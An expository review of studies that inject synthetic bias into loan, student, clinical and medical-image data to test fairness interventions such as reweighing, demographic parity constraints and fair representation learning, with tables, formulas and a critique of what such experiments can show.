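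An applicant in the privileged group starts with wealth between 50 and 89, compared with 30 to 59 in the protected group. The chances of having a job, a car and a house are 90%, 80% and 60% in the privileged group and 70%, 50% and 30% in the protected group. The program computes a trust level from education and wealth, and applicants whose trust level is high enough may join a network. Each member connects to at most three others and occasionally exchanges money with them, and the member's trust level moves towards their average. Most members come from the privileged group, so the network adds to that group's initial advantage.

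Two settings add further bias. One varies the privileged group's share of applicants from 50% to 80%. The other multiplies each privileged applicant's loan score by $1+\beta$ and each protected applicant's by $1-\beta$, with $\beta$ at 0, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, a privileged applicant ends up with four times the score of a protected applicant who started with the same score. The program approves applicants who score above a threshold, then flips 5% of the labels to imitate recording errors.

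Combining the four values of each setting gives 16 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one for 10,000 time steps. They trained one classifier once on all the data (offline) and updated another after every 100 applicants (online). They tried ordinary reweighing, a manual version that gave the groups weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and exponentiated gradient with either a demographic parity or an equalized odds constraint. The table shows in how many of the 16 scenarios each option ranked first.

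| | Offline, performance | Offline, fairness | Online, performance | Online, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reweighing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Manual weights | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Equalized odds | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Demographic parity clearly did best on fairness, partly because of how fairness was scored. The score combines the gap in approval rates, which the method directly minimizes, with the gap in true positive rates, which it doesn't target but which also shrank considerably. Offline, equalized odds was often fairer than the ordinary model, but mostly by a negligible amount.

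The performance rankings are less informative about the quality of decisions. Inácio and colleagues describe one label per applicant, which already reflects the boost and the penalty, so a model scores well by reproducing the bias. They conclude that interventions always reduce predictive performance somewhat, which is the usual finding when researchers score models against biased labels. That conclusion also fits poorly with the 14 first places for equalized odds. In the online comparison, exponentiated gradient could not work with the online classifier, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, so the researchers used boosted trees instead. Some of the difference in performance may therefore come from the new model rather than the constraint.

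### How the constraint changed the use of features

Inácio and colleagues also examined which features the classifiers relied on, using Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features. A second-order value measures what two features contribute together beyond their separate contributions. If $v(S)$ is the prediction from a set of features $S$, the calculation averages this quantity for features $i$ and $j$ over the possible sets:

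$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

If a job adds 10 points to an applicant's predicted chance of a loan, a good loan history adds 20, and both together add 40, the interaction is 10 points. A negative interaction means the two features largely contain the same information.

The researchers graphed the model before and after imposing demographic parity, with features as nodes and interactions as lines. In the least biased offline scenario, loan history dominated the ordinary model's prediction, and the constraint spread that feature's influence over other features and pairs. In the most biased scenario, dominant features such as the loan amount lost much of their weight, but the strongest interaction remained, probably because removing it would have reduced accuracy more than the method allows. Redundant pairs mostly stayed the same.

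These diagrams explain the decision for one randomly chosen applicant for each type of classifier, although Inácio and colleagues report that the patterns held in most cases. A wider spread of influence across features also doesn't show that decisions became more accurate or fairer, because a model could shift weight from one strong proxy for group membership to five weak ones and treat applicants much as before.

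### Group differences in difficulty as a warning sign

Users rarely know which biases a dataset contains, so a warning sign that works for any of them would be valuable. In *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) asked whether unfairness follows when one group is harder to classify than the other. They generated 73 datasets with the *Bias on Demand* equations, using one type of bias at a time at up to 12 strengths, and trained three algorithms on them.

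Suárez Ferreira and colleagues then searched for association rules, which are if-then patterns that recur across many cases. They found 24 rules linking unfair results to differences between the groups in how unevenly the labels split into positive and negative, and in how many people are borderline. A borderline person closely resembles someone with the opposite label. After checking the rules on 30 real datasets, the researchers propose such differences as an early indicator of unfair results.

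Part of the link is nearly arithmetic, since an accurate model fails demographic parity whenever one group has a larger share of positive labels. The share of borderline people is more informative because it could reveal a problem that the pass rates hide. In the school with a recorded gap of zero, the labels split 60 to 40 for both sexes, but the 12 wrongly failed boys probably resemble boys who passed. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues did not simulate combined biases, so it is unknown whether the indicator would catch such a case.

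### How the number of settings grows

With $k$ types of bias at $s$ strengths each, testing them one at a time takes $k \times s$ datasets, and testing every combination takes $s^k$. For four biases at ten strengths, that is 40 datasets one at a time and 10,000 in combination. Comparing an ordinary model with eight interventions on each of the 10,000 datasets requires 90,000 trained models, even with one run each and a single source of data. Testing only pairs of biases still takes 600 datasets and 5,400 models. Some researchers working with clinical data also combine interventions, and eight interventions form 28 pairs.

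The order of the biases can also matter. If the school's weakest boys leave before the teachers mark anyone down, those who leave would have failed anyway. If boys leave because of their marks, some of them will be boys the teachers wrongly failed.

Each study therefore covers only part of the possible range of combinations and strengths. Castelnovo and colleagues tested many combinations at one strength, and Inácio and colleagues varied only two settings. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues tested a range of strengths but not combinations. Theory can cover all combinations and strengths at once, and Blum and Stangl's conditions do so for random deletion and relabelling, but only where their assumptions hold. For a particular lender or school, it would make more sense to start with the biases that people there have reason to suspect, and to test those together over a wide range of strengths.

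## Clinical records and medical images

Hospital data can include hundreds of variables for each patient, or whole images, so testing every combination of biases is even less practical than with loan data. *FairSelect*, a toolkit for clinical prediction, narrows the task by pairing each intervention with a synthetic dataset containing a bias that the intervention should be able to correct.

### One dataset for each intervention

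*FairSelect* bases its synthetic patients on a real study of glaucoma treatment. The program draws race, gender, blood pressure, medication history and other features from distributions that resemble the real ones, then turns each patient's risk into an outcome. One dataset has only ordinary variation between groups, and each of the others adds a distortion:

| Distortion | Intervention it tests |
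|---|---|
| Very few patients from some groups, and hardly any with a positive outcome | SMOTE, which creates extra patients by interpolating between existing ones |
| Outcome associated with group | Reweighing |
| Wrong labels near the decision boundary | Massaging within each group |
| Predictions that depend directly on group | A training penalty on that dependence |
| Features that predict the outcome differently in each group | A separate model for each group |
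| Measurements shifted in some groups | Standardizing the features |
| Errors that remain in some groups after training | Multiaccuracy boosting, which repeatedly corrects such errors |
| Scores distributed differently in each group | Group-specific thresholds |
| Many scores close to the threshold | Reject-option adjustment |

Single interventions narrowed the equalized-odds gap by an average of 1.8 percentage points and the demographic parity gap by 1.5, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Combinations of interventions narrowed the gaps by 3.3 and 2.9 points, but accuracy fell by 2.1. Combining interventions nearly doubled the improvement in fairness but made the loss of accuracy more than five times as large. Some combinations did worse than one of their interventions used alone.

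This design is a good check on the software. If massaging can't reduce a disparity caused by wrong labels near the boundary, something is probably wrong with the code or the idea behind it. But the design can't rank the interventions, because each was tested on a different kind of bias, at a strength the researchers chose. If massaging produced a larger improvement than reweighing, that might only mean the label bias was easier to correct. A fair ranking would require running every intervention on every dataset, which would also reveal side effects such as massaging's overcorrection in the student records when successful men were missing.

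The same toolkit did much worse on real records. The task was to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Single interventions narrowed the equalized-odds gap in only 22% of runs and widened it by 7 points on average. Combinations narrowed it in 26% of runs but widened it by 16 points on average. The best combination, reweighing plus an ensemble trained on group-balanced samples, cut a random forest's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with almost no change in accuracy. However, the random forest was already the fairest of the seven ordinary models, and picking the best of many runs after seeing the results tends to select runs that did well partly by chance.

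Nobody knows which biases the stroke records contain, so the interventions could no longer be matched to a known bias. The patients also differed between the development and test data, with the share of Black patients rising from 9% to 28% and the stroke rate from 7% to 15%. Some of the fairness figures may rest on very few patients. The ordinary decision tree had an equalized-odds gap of 100 percentage points, which is possible only if a model flags every patient with a given outcome in one subgroup and none with that outcome in another.

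### Digits on coloured backgrounds

A developer can delete the column for sex from a table of patient records, but an image has no such column. A network can treat two groups differently only if it can infer the group from the picture. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, made this inference very easy by marking the group with background colour, blue for the disadvantaged group and red for the advantaged one. They used 50,000 handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive label and odd digits as the negative. They varied the share of blue backgrounds among even and odd digits in training, and always tested on a balanced set.

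The experiment compared two ordinary networks with seven variants of three fairness methods. LAFTR trains a network to represent the image in a way that keeps a second network, the adversary, from predicting the group. CFair uses two adversaries, one for each label. FFVAE is designed to split the representation into one part that holds the group and another that holds everything else. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, in percentage points. The LAFTR column shows the variant that did best under strong correlation.

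| Blue backgrounds among even and odd digits | Ordinary, fully connected | Ordinary, convolutional | LAFTR | CFair | FFVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 95%, 3 | 96%, 2 | 97%, 1 | 94%, 2 | 91%, 2 |
| 10% and 90% | 81%, 35 | 88%, 22 | 92%, 15 | 82%, 33 | 71%, 55 |
| 1% and 99% | 56%, 85 | 56%, 88 | 67%, 66 | 55%, 89 | 51%, 97 |

These figures overstate how well every method performs, because Reddy and colleagues report the best test result for each measure separately, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different settings. Even so, no method handled the strongest correlation well. LAFTR and CFair use fully connected networks, so the first column is the fairer baseline for them. LAFTR improved on it considerably, but CFair barely did. FFVAE did worse than the ordinary convolutional network.

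All the labels are correct here, so this is a form of selection bias. In the student records, strong features protected models against it. A digit's shape is a very strong feature, so by the odds equation of Favier and colleagues it should have helped here too. If a digit's shape makes it 99.9% likely to be even, the strongest bias setting lowers that to about 91% on a blue background, still far above one half. The networks did much worse, probably because colour is easier to learn than shape, and a strong feature protects a network only if the network learns to use it.

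Reducing the share of blue images equally among even and odd digits harmed the convolutional network less than the fully connected one. When blue images made up 1% of the training data, accuracy on blue images was 95% for the convolutional network and 72% for the fully connected network. At 0.1%, the figures were 88% and 58%. The finding from tabular data that random deletion is mostly harmless therefore depends on the type of network.

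In another test, the researchers left colour balanced and placed a small grey box at the top left of 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, but the fairness measures, which compared blue with red, did not drop consistently across the models. An auditor who checked only colour, the recorded attribute, could have missed the problem.

### Simulated brain scans

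*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to three-dimensional brain scans, using a generator called SimBA. SimBA deforms a template of an average brain in stages, using patterns of variation from 50 real scans. The first deformation affects the whole brain and creates an individual. The second changes a small region on the left side and determines whether that person has the "disease". The third, applied to only some people, changes another region and marks them as members of a group.

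The dataset has 2,002 simulated people, about half of them with the disease. The group mark appears in 70% of the people with the disease and 30% of those without it. The researchers made three versions of everyone's scan: one with no mark, one with the mark next to the diseased region, and one with the mark in the opposite hemisphere. They trained the same network on each version from the same five starting points, so only the mark could cause a difference.

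The table shows how much higher the true positive rate was for the marked group, in percentage points:

| Training method | No mark added | Mark near the disease | Mark far from the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.0 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| Reweighing | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Unlearning | −1.5 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Separate model for each group | 22.9 | 20.6 | 19.7 |

Reweighing nearly eliminated the gap, as it did for missing students. Stanley and colleagues point out that reweighing has a mixed record on real medical images, and suggest adding more sources of bias to the simulation to find out why.

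Unlearning trains the network until its internal representation no longer predicts the group. Predictions of the group did fall to chance level, but a gap remained. In the digit experiment, LAFTR reduced the gaps even though a classifier could still recover the background colour from its representation almost perfectly. So hiding the group from a network is different from treating the groups fairly. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3% on the scans without a mark, where there was nothing to unlearn.

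The separate models failed because 70% of the marked group had the disease, compared with 30% of the other group, and each model learned its own group's rate. The gap was just as large without the visible mark. On real scans, a researcher would have had no unmarked version for comparison and might have attributed the gap to anatomy.

The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.7% when the researchers added the nearby mark, whereas the reweighed network reached only 84.3%. The test scans had the same 70/30 split, so relying on the mark raised accuracy. The published error rates imply that if the mark were unrelated to the disease, the ordinary network would be right about 83.2% of the time and the reweighed one about 84.6%. As with the tables of loans and students, testing on biased data ranked the two models in the wrong order.

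*Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) later reused the generator to make two sets of 312 scans, one with a weak group mark and one with a strong mark. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) objects that SimBA covers only local deformations and simulated imaging artefacts, while real images contain many interacting biases.

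### How well a network can infer the group

Some patient groups are much easier to identify from real medical images than others. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained networks to predict patients' sex, age, race or skin type from five sets of images. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for sex was 0.64 from photographs of the retina and 0.99 from one set of chest X-rays.

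This matters because a network's estimate for an image is a blend of what it has learned about each group:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

Suppose an image indicates a 60% chance of disease, but the training data record a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy. For that group, the recorded chance is 45%. If the image suggests with probability $g$ that the patient belongs to that group, a network trained on these data estimates the chance of disease as $60 - 15g$ percent. With a cut-off of 50%, it misses the disease only when $g$ is above two thirds. Ceccon and colleagues found a similar effect when they added proxies to tables, but here the effect on the estimate increases with $g$.

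Jones and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, then scored the networks on unaltered labels. When the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the AUC rose, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall.

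However, low separability can hide harm. If enough labels are wrong to impair a network that can't tell the groups apart, it will miss disease equally often in both, so measures that compare the groups will show no difference.

### Wrong labels in mammograms

The size of the mislabelled group matters too. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used about 192,000 mammograms, which a network had to sort into dense and non-dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart.

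The researchers mislabelled one group at a time, changing 30% of its patients in the lower of the two dense categories to non-dense. They then set the network's threshold to give a false positive rate of 10% on a validation set whose labels were either correct or biased in the same way. The table gives the share of the mislabelled group's dense images that the network identified, measured against the correct test labels.

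| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No bias | Biased training, correct validation labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |

When the mislabelled group was small and recognizable, the network gave its images lower scores, but the threshold depended mainly on the scores of the other images, so correct validation labels helped little. The false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 7% to 1%, which suggests that the network could still rank these images but scored them too low. A separate threshold for Fujifilm, set with correct labels, might recover much of the loss, though Stanley and colleagues did not try this.

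For Hologic, correct validation labels almost solved the problem, but biased ones led to very poor results. This is partly because, based on the published image counts, about 19% of the images recorded as non-dense were really dense once the Hologic errors were added. Flagging one of these counts as a false positive, so a 10% limit on false positives allows the network to flag at most about half of them. The errors were random within the affected category, so the same threshold also misses roughly half of the correctly labelled images in that category. A hospital in this position could gain a lot from checking the labels it uses to set the threshold, even if it can't afford to correct the training data.

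### Removing the group from the picture

The nearest equivalent of blinding for images is fair representation learning, such as unlearning or LAFTR, which trains a network to keep information about the group out of its internal representation. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that it can't improve performance when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Group information that helps predict the label in the training data also helps on the test data, so removing it makes predictions worse. If it doesn't help, a well-trained ordinary network already doesn't use it. The proof assumes there is enough data for the ordinary network to learn only what is relevant.

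Fair representation learning could still help if the training data are biased and the test data are not. To test this, Jones and colleagues reused the five image datasets and altered half of one group's positive cases in the training data by blurring the images, deleting them or labelling them negative. They left the test data unaltered. Over 660 training runs, the method clearly helped only with blurred images, and only where the group was easy to infer. It helped little with deleted or mislabelled cases. Where the group was hard to infer, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the network lost features of the disease along with features of the group.

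This is almost the opposite of blinding in tables, which worked well against wrong labels and missing students but did harm when a test understated women's ability. One reason is that deleting a column removes exactly one thing, whereas a network has to learn what to discard. Another is that women's scores in the admissions simulation were still too low when the model made its decisions. The blurring affected only the training images, so anything the network had learned from it was useless on the test images.

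## What the experiments can and cannot show

Hiding the sensitive attribute helped models trained on tabular data with some students missing, but it did little for networks trained on medical image data with some images missing. Because the researchers had added the bias themselves, they could tell what caused the damage and how much of it an intervention repaired, at least in the data they had altered.

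A single experiment of this kind can refute a general claim. For example, if a fairer model is sometimes more accurate on the reference labels, then it's false that fairness always reduces accuracy. Likewise, blinding isn't always harmless if it creates new gaps when a test understates women's ability.

Experiments can also reveal conditions under which an intervention is bound to fail. Akpinar and colleagues found that when labels are noisy and base rates differ, equalized odds excludes the optimal rule, no matter how much data a researcher collects.

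Showing that an intervention works is harder. Success on a few altered datasets is weaker evidence about a lender's own files, where the truth behind the labels, the form of the bias and the model may all differ.

### Three views of the same gap

A researcher who scores a model against reference labels has to decide what the data would look like without bias. Baumann and colleagues summarize two accounts of the moral assumptions behind that choice. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision, such as skill or determination, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly. Hertweck and colleagues add people's potential, which unfair treatment may have kept them from realizing.

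Suppose girls score ten points lower than boys on a test. The views differ about where the gap begins:

| View | Potential | Actual skill | Test score | Meaning of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | Not considered | Differs | Differs | A real difference that decisions may reflect |
| We are all equal | Not considered | Same | Differs | Measurement bias |
| We are all equal in potential | Same | Differs | Differs | Historical bias, which Hertweck and colleagues call "life bias" |

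A college that takes the first view can use the scores as they are. One that takes the second view should correct them, because it considers them wrong. One that takes the third view accepts the scores as accurate and has to decide whether girls should lose out because of whatever held them back.

Critics can fairly object that the researcher in a bias-injection experiment assumes what an unbiased world would look like. But anyone who scores a model against the labels in the Adult dataset, as in the usual benchmarks, also assumes that those labels are correct. In a bias-injection experiment the assumption is at least explicit, and other researchers can repeat the experiment with a different one.

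### Different histories, identical records

It would be convenient if the data could settle which view is right. The generator's own equations show why they usually can't. Imagine two histories for the lender's files. In the first, women's true repayment scores are $\beta$ lower than those of similar men. In the second, women's true scores are just as high as men's, but clerks take off $\beta$ when they fill in the files. If random recording errors are equally large in both, the recorded score in either history is

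$$P_S = \alpha_R R - \alpha_Q Q - \beta A + N_S + N_{P_S}.$$

The features and the cut-off are also the same, so the two histories produce files with the same distribution. Accuracy, the approval gap and every other metric calculated from the files will therefore be the same on average, and we cannot use them to tell which history is true. The earlier example, in which a woman's file looked the same whether she would have repaid or defaulted, is a specific case of this.

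The files would also look the same if the gap were partly real and partly caused by the clerks, because they depend only on the sum of the two penalties. But approving both groups at the same rate raises true accuracy if the clerks caused the whole gap and lowers it if the gap is real.

A recorded gap could also arise because people are missing from the data. Favier and colleagues prove that this selection bias can account for any recorded gap between groups that were originally equal. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the files are creditworthy, the odds are 3:2 for men and 2:3 for women. Equal groups would produce these figures if creditworthy women were only four ninths as likely to have a file as women who were not creditworthy, which is what happened when branch staff sent away 50 of 90 creditworthy women.

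Even when a researcher knows the type of bias, its strength may remain unknown. Favier and colleagues give this example of 90 men and 90 women:

| Degree | Men recorded as qualified | Women recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

If men and women are equally likely to be qualified overall and any labelling errors were random within each sex, the true share of qualified people could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. If it is two thirds, an assessor could have produced the records by marking one in three qualified women and one in six qualified men as unqualified. If it is one third, the assessor could have marked one in three unqualified men and one in six unqualified women as qualified. The right number of people to approve is 120 in the first case and 60 in the second.

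These figures rule out the explanation that men and women were equally qualified at each degree level but some were randomly mislabelled. The recorded rates match for bachelor's degrees and doctorates, so the error rates would have to match too, which would leave the gap among people with master's degrees unexplained. Choosing between the remaining explanations requires information from outside the records, such as a second assessment of the same people.

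### Why two studies disagree about accuracy

Baumann and colleagues found that demographic parity lowered accuracy, especially as historical bias grew. Legast and colleagues reported no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. These results are compatible because the two studies evaluated their models against different reference data.

In the historical-bias experiments, injustice had already changed who could repay or do well in a course, so the reference labels differed between men and women. In the student records, men and women passed at nearly the same rate before the researchers added bias.

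A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose two groups make up shares $w_0$ and $w_1$ of the population and have true base rates $p_0$ and $p_1$. If a model approves both groups at the same rate, its share of wrong decisions is at least

$$\min(w_0,w_1)\,|p_0-p_1|.$$

Any difference between a group's approval rate and its base rate comes from wrong decisions, and there are fewest of these when only the smaller group's approval rate changes. At a historical bias of strength 4, the base rates are 62% and 30% in groups of equal size, so even a perfect predictor would lose 16 percentage points of accuracy if it had to approve both groups at the same rate. Real models lose less because they already make mistakes. The same calculation gives a minimum loss of 0.5 points for the STEM course, 0.3 for the social science course and zero for the balanced Portuguese data, so Legast and colleagues'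 interventions had almost no accuracy to lose in this way.

The studies agree when they make similar assumptions about the world. Baumann and colleagues also found that demographic parity raised accuracy under label bias, where men and women were equally creditworthy. Legast and colleagues found that fairness need not reduce accuracy, although some of their interventions did.

Favier and colleagues trace the wider dispute to two different aims. If fairness is a legal limit on a model, developers will want to stay as close to the recorded labels as the limit allows, and making the model fairer will usually make it less accurate. If the aim is to predict what would happen in a fair world, accuracy on that world's labels is itself a measure of fairness. Legast and colleagues take the second position, and cite a proof by Dutta and colleagues that ideal populations can exist in which fairness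 and accuracy agree. The proof doesn't show that a lender's applicants come from such a population.

### Results that follow from the equations

Some findings were largely built into the data. Demographic parity repaired label bias so well because the penalty was the same for every woman, and blinding succeeded on student records in which sex and passing were almost unrelated. A good result is even less surprising when researchers build a dataset to match an intervention, as with the synthetic patients in *FairSelect*.

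Experiments with deliberately added bias can show only a limited amount about other data, but they are still useful because the consequences of simple equations can be hard to foresee. For example, few people would have guessed that equal opportunity works when wrong labels are random but fails when most of them belong to women near the cut-off.

Other results weren't settled in advance, such as how poorly reweighing performed in Favier and colleagues' experiments or how much data equalized odds needed in the sandbox. Akpinar and colleagues state that they chose their settings early and never changed them to obtain a particular result. This is a useful safeguard, because a researcher who can set every parameter can make many interventions look good.

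A more direct test is to change the equations, as Baumann and colleagues did with their non-linear label bias.

### Group membership as a switch

Real bias is rarely a fixed penalty for everyone in a group. Favier and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. The spending gap presumably varied with insurance, distance from a hospital and the choices of individual doctors.

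Their other example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its model relied on a register full of tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreign nationals. Favier and colleagues nevertheless assume that bias depends mainly on the sensitive attribute, a simplification they need for the mathematics. Akpinar and colleagues describe the biases they inject as "highly simplified".

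The term $\beta A$ also faces a philosophical objection, because it makes group membership look like a switch. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that a causal diagram with arrows leading out of "sex" represents sex as a self-contained trait that then produces social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects, perhaps including expectations about who looks after children, are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, removing the "effects" one at a time would change the category itself, contrary to the diagram's assumption.

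Baumann and colleagues have a partial answer. They define bias as a systematic difference between groups, and say that multiplying a penalty by $A$ involves no explicit assumption about the causal paths behind the difference. On this reading, $\beta A$ only describes how far women's scores fall below men's, not what would happen to a particular woman if she were a man.

In most of the experiments, researchers need only people's features, recorded labels and reference labels to score a model, and the score doesn't depend on the theory of how those came about. This reasoning works less well when an experiment changes someone's group and keeps the rest of the record the same. Castiglione and colleagues could make that change because their "group" was a label from a telescope dataset, but there may be no equivalent change for sex.

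The objection also applies to the world without historical bias. The generator creates that world by setting the penalty on women's salaries to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. In a real society, equal pay would probably also change where women live and which jobs they take.

### Models, tuning and sample size

An experiment's results can also depend on choices unrelated to bias. According to Legast and colleagues, a 2025 comparison of interventions by Ganesh and colleagues found that the learning pipeline influences the results, and that tuning a model's settings can shrink the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An intervention may therefore look worse only because the researchers chose settings that suited the other interventions.

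In the student experiments, the random forests had trees at most six levels deep, with at least ten students in every final branch. Most other settings were the software's defaults. All the interventions started from the same kind of forest, so different settings can't explain why massaging did well with wrong labels and badly with missing students. However, deeper trees or separate tuning for each method might change the ranking of the eight methods.

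Small test sets make fairness measurements noisy. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, the gap in true positive rates on German credit averaged 7 percentage points before they added any bias, with a standard deviation of 13. Each test set had 100 of the dataset's 1,000 people, and only about 11 of those 100 were both creditworthy and aged 25 or under. A single decision therefore changes that group's true positive rate by about nine percentage points.

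### Looking for signs of bias in real data

Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating results from their sandbox as "proof" that an intervention works, or doesn't work, in practice. They offer the results as hypotheses for further study and consider practical use appropriate only when the user understands the bias in the real data well. Using such a result therefore starts with finding out which biases the dataset may contain.

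Ceccon and colleagues first measured which biases do the most harm. They trained ordinary models, without the sensitive attribute, on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. The next table shows the gap between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Proxy strength is the AUC of a model that predicts the group from the other features.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | No added bias | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positives relabelled | All its positives relabelled |
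|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime rates, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

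Deleting 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by at most three points. Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly only for sex in Adult and in the chest X-rays, and narrowed it for marital status. Wrong labels did much more harm, especially where proxies were strong. Where proxies were weak, as in COMPAS and the employment data, relabelling also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate, so a small gap in those rows can hide harm to both groups.

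Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two biases. With 20% of the positives relabelled, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that leaving the group out can be better than including it with biased labels. The evidence for this is uneven. The gap narrowed by 13 points for marital status but by only one point in two other cases, and in five of the six the standard deviation was larger than the average change.

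The two exceptions, COMPAS and the chest X-rays, are doubtful as well. Relabelling a group can't make a difference once that group has been removed, so the figures in the table imply that the gap narrowed by five points for COMPAS and three for the X-rays. In the published comparison, the gap widened by two and three points respectively.

Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use the weak effect of underrepresentation as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Their experiment tests only random deletion. Their "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, and one of them already had a gap of 36 points. The study therefore measures the effect of adding more bias, regardless of how accurate the original labels were.

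They then proposed three measures that a developer can calculate without any unbiased data:

- For underrepresentation, the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- For proxies, the AUC in the table above.
- For label bias, a *separation difference*, which measures whether a model ranks people less reliably when the disadvantaged group is involved.

To calculate the separation difference, let $U_{ij}$ be the chance that the model scores a random positive person from group $i$ above a random negative person from group $j$. With $a$ for the advantaged group and $d$ for the disadvantaged one,

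$$\mathrm{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(U_{ad}-U_{da})+(U_{aa}-U_{dd})\big].$$

When Ceccon and colleagues injected one type of bias at a time, the measure corresponding to that bias rose and the others stayed fairly stable. The main exception was the COMPAS dataset, where the separation difference hardly changed when they added label bias.

Together, the three measures form a *Data Bias Profile*. The profile for marital status in Adult indicated strong proxies and considerable label bias, while the employment data scored low on both. As expected from the profiles, removing the feature most closely related to the group greatly reduced unfairness in Adult but made little difference in the employment data.

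The profile is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it can't confirm that labels are wrong. The experiments show that adding label bias raises the separation difference, but correct labels can produce a high value too. If men do repay more often, a model will tend to score them higher, so creditworthy men will outrank uncreditworthy women more often than creditworthy women outrank uncreditworthy men. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no threshold for how much bias is too much.

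### How much label bias would overturn a finding

Even when nobody knows how many labels are wrong, researchers can work out how many would have to be wrong to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending. Court data record rearrests, so they miss people who reoffend without getting caught, whom the paper calls hidden recidivists. To keep the analysis simple, the paper assumes that there are no false arrests and that all hidden recidivists are white, but it also shows how to drop the assumption about race.

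Imagine 100 white defendants, 40 of whom the police rearrest. A tool rates 21 of those 40 as high risk, along with 14 of the other 60. Its error rates are then close to those of COMPAS for white defendants. Now suppose that 12 of the 60 were hidden recidivists:

| | As recorded | If the tool rated all 12 high risk | If it rated none of them high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 19 of 40 (48%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 31 of 52 (60%) |
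| Others rated high risk | 14 of 60 (23%) | 2 of 48 (4%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

In general, let $r$ be the share of the group with a rearrest, $m$ the share with a rearrest and a low-risk rating, and $\alpha$ the share who are hidden recidivists. The true false negative rate then lies between

$$\frac{m}{r+\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+\alpha}{r+\alpha}.$$

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. Some readers attributed these gaps to different rearrest rates. If $\alpha$ were 12%, white defendants would reoffend at the rate recorded for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that the error gaps would then be larger than they appear for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists.

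One of their conclusions holds for any $\alpha$. The gap in false negative rates shrinks only if the tool rated more than about 52% of the hidden recidivists as high risk, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks only if it rated fewer than about 23% of them that way. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one of the two gaps is at least as large as it looks.

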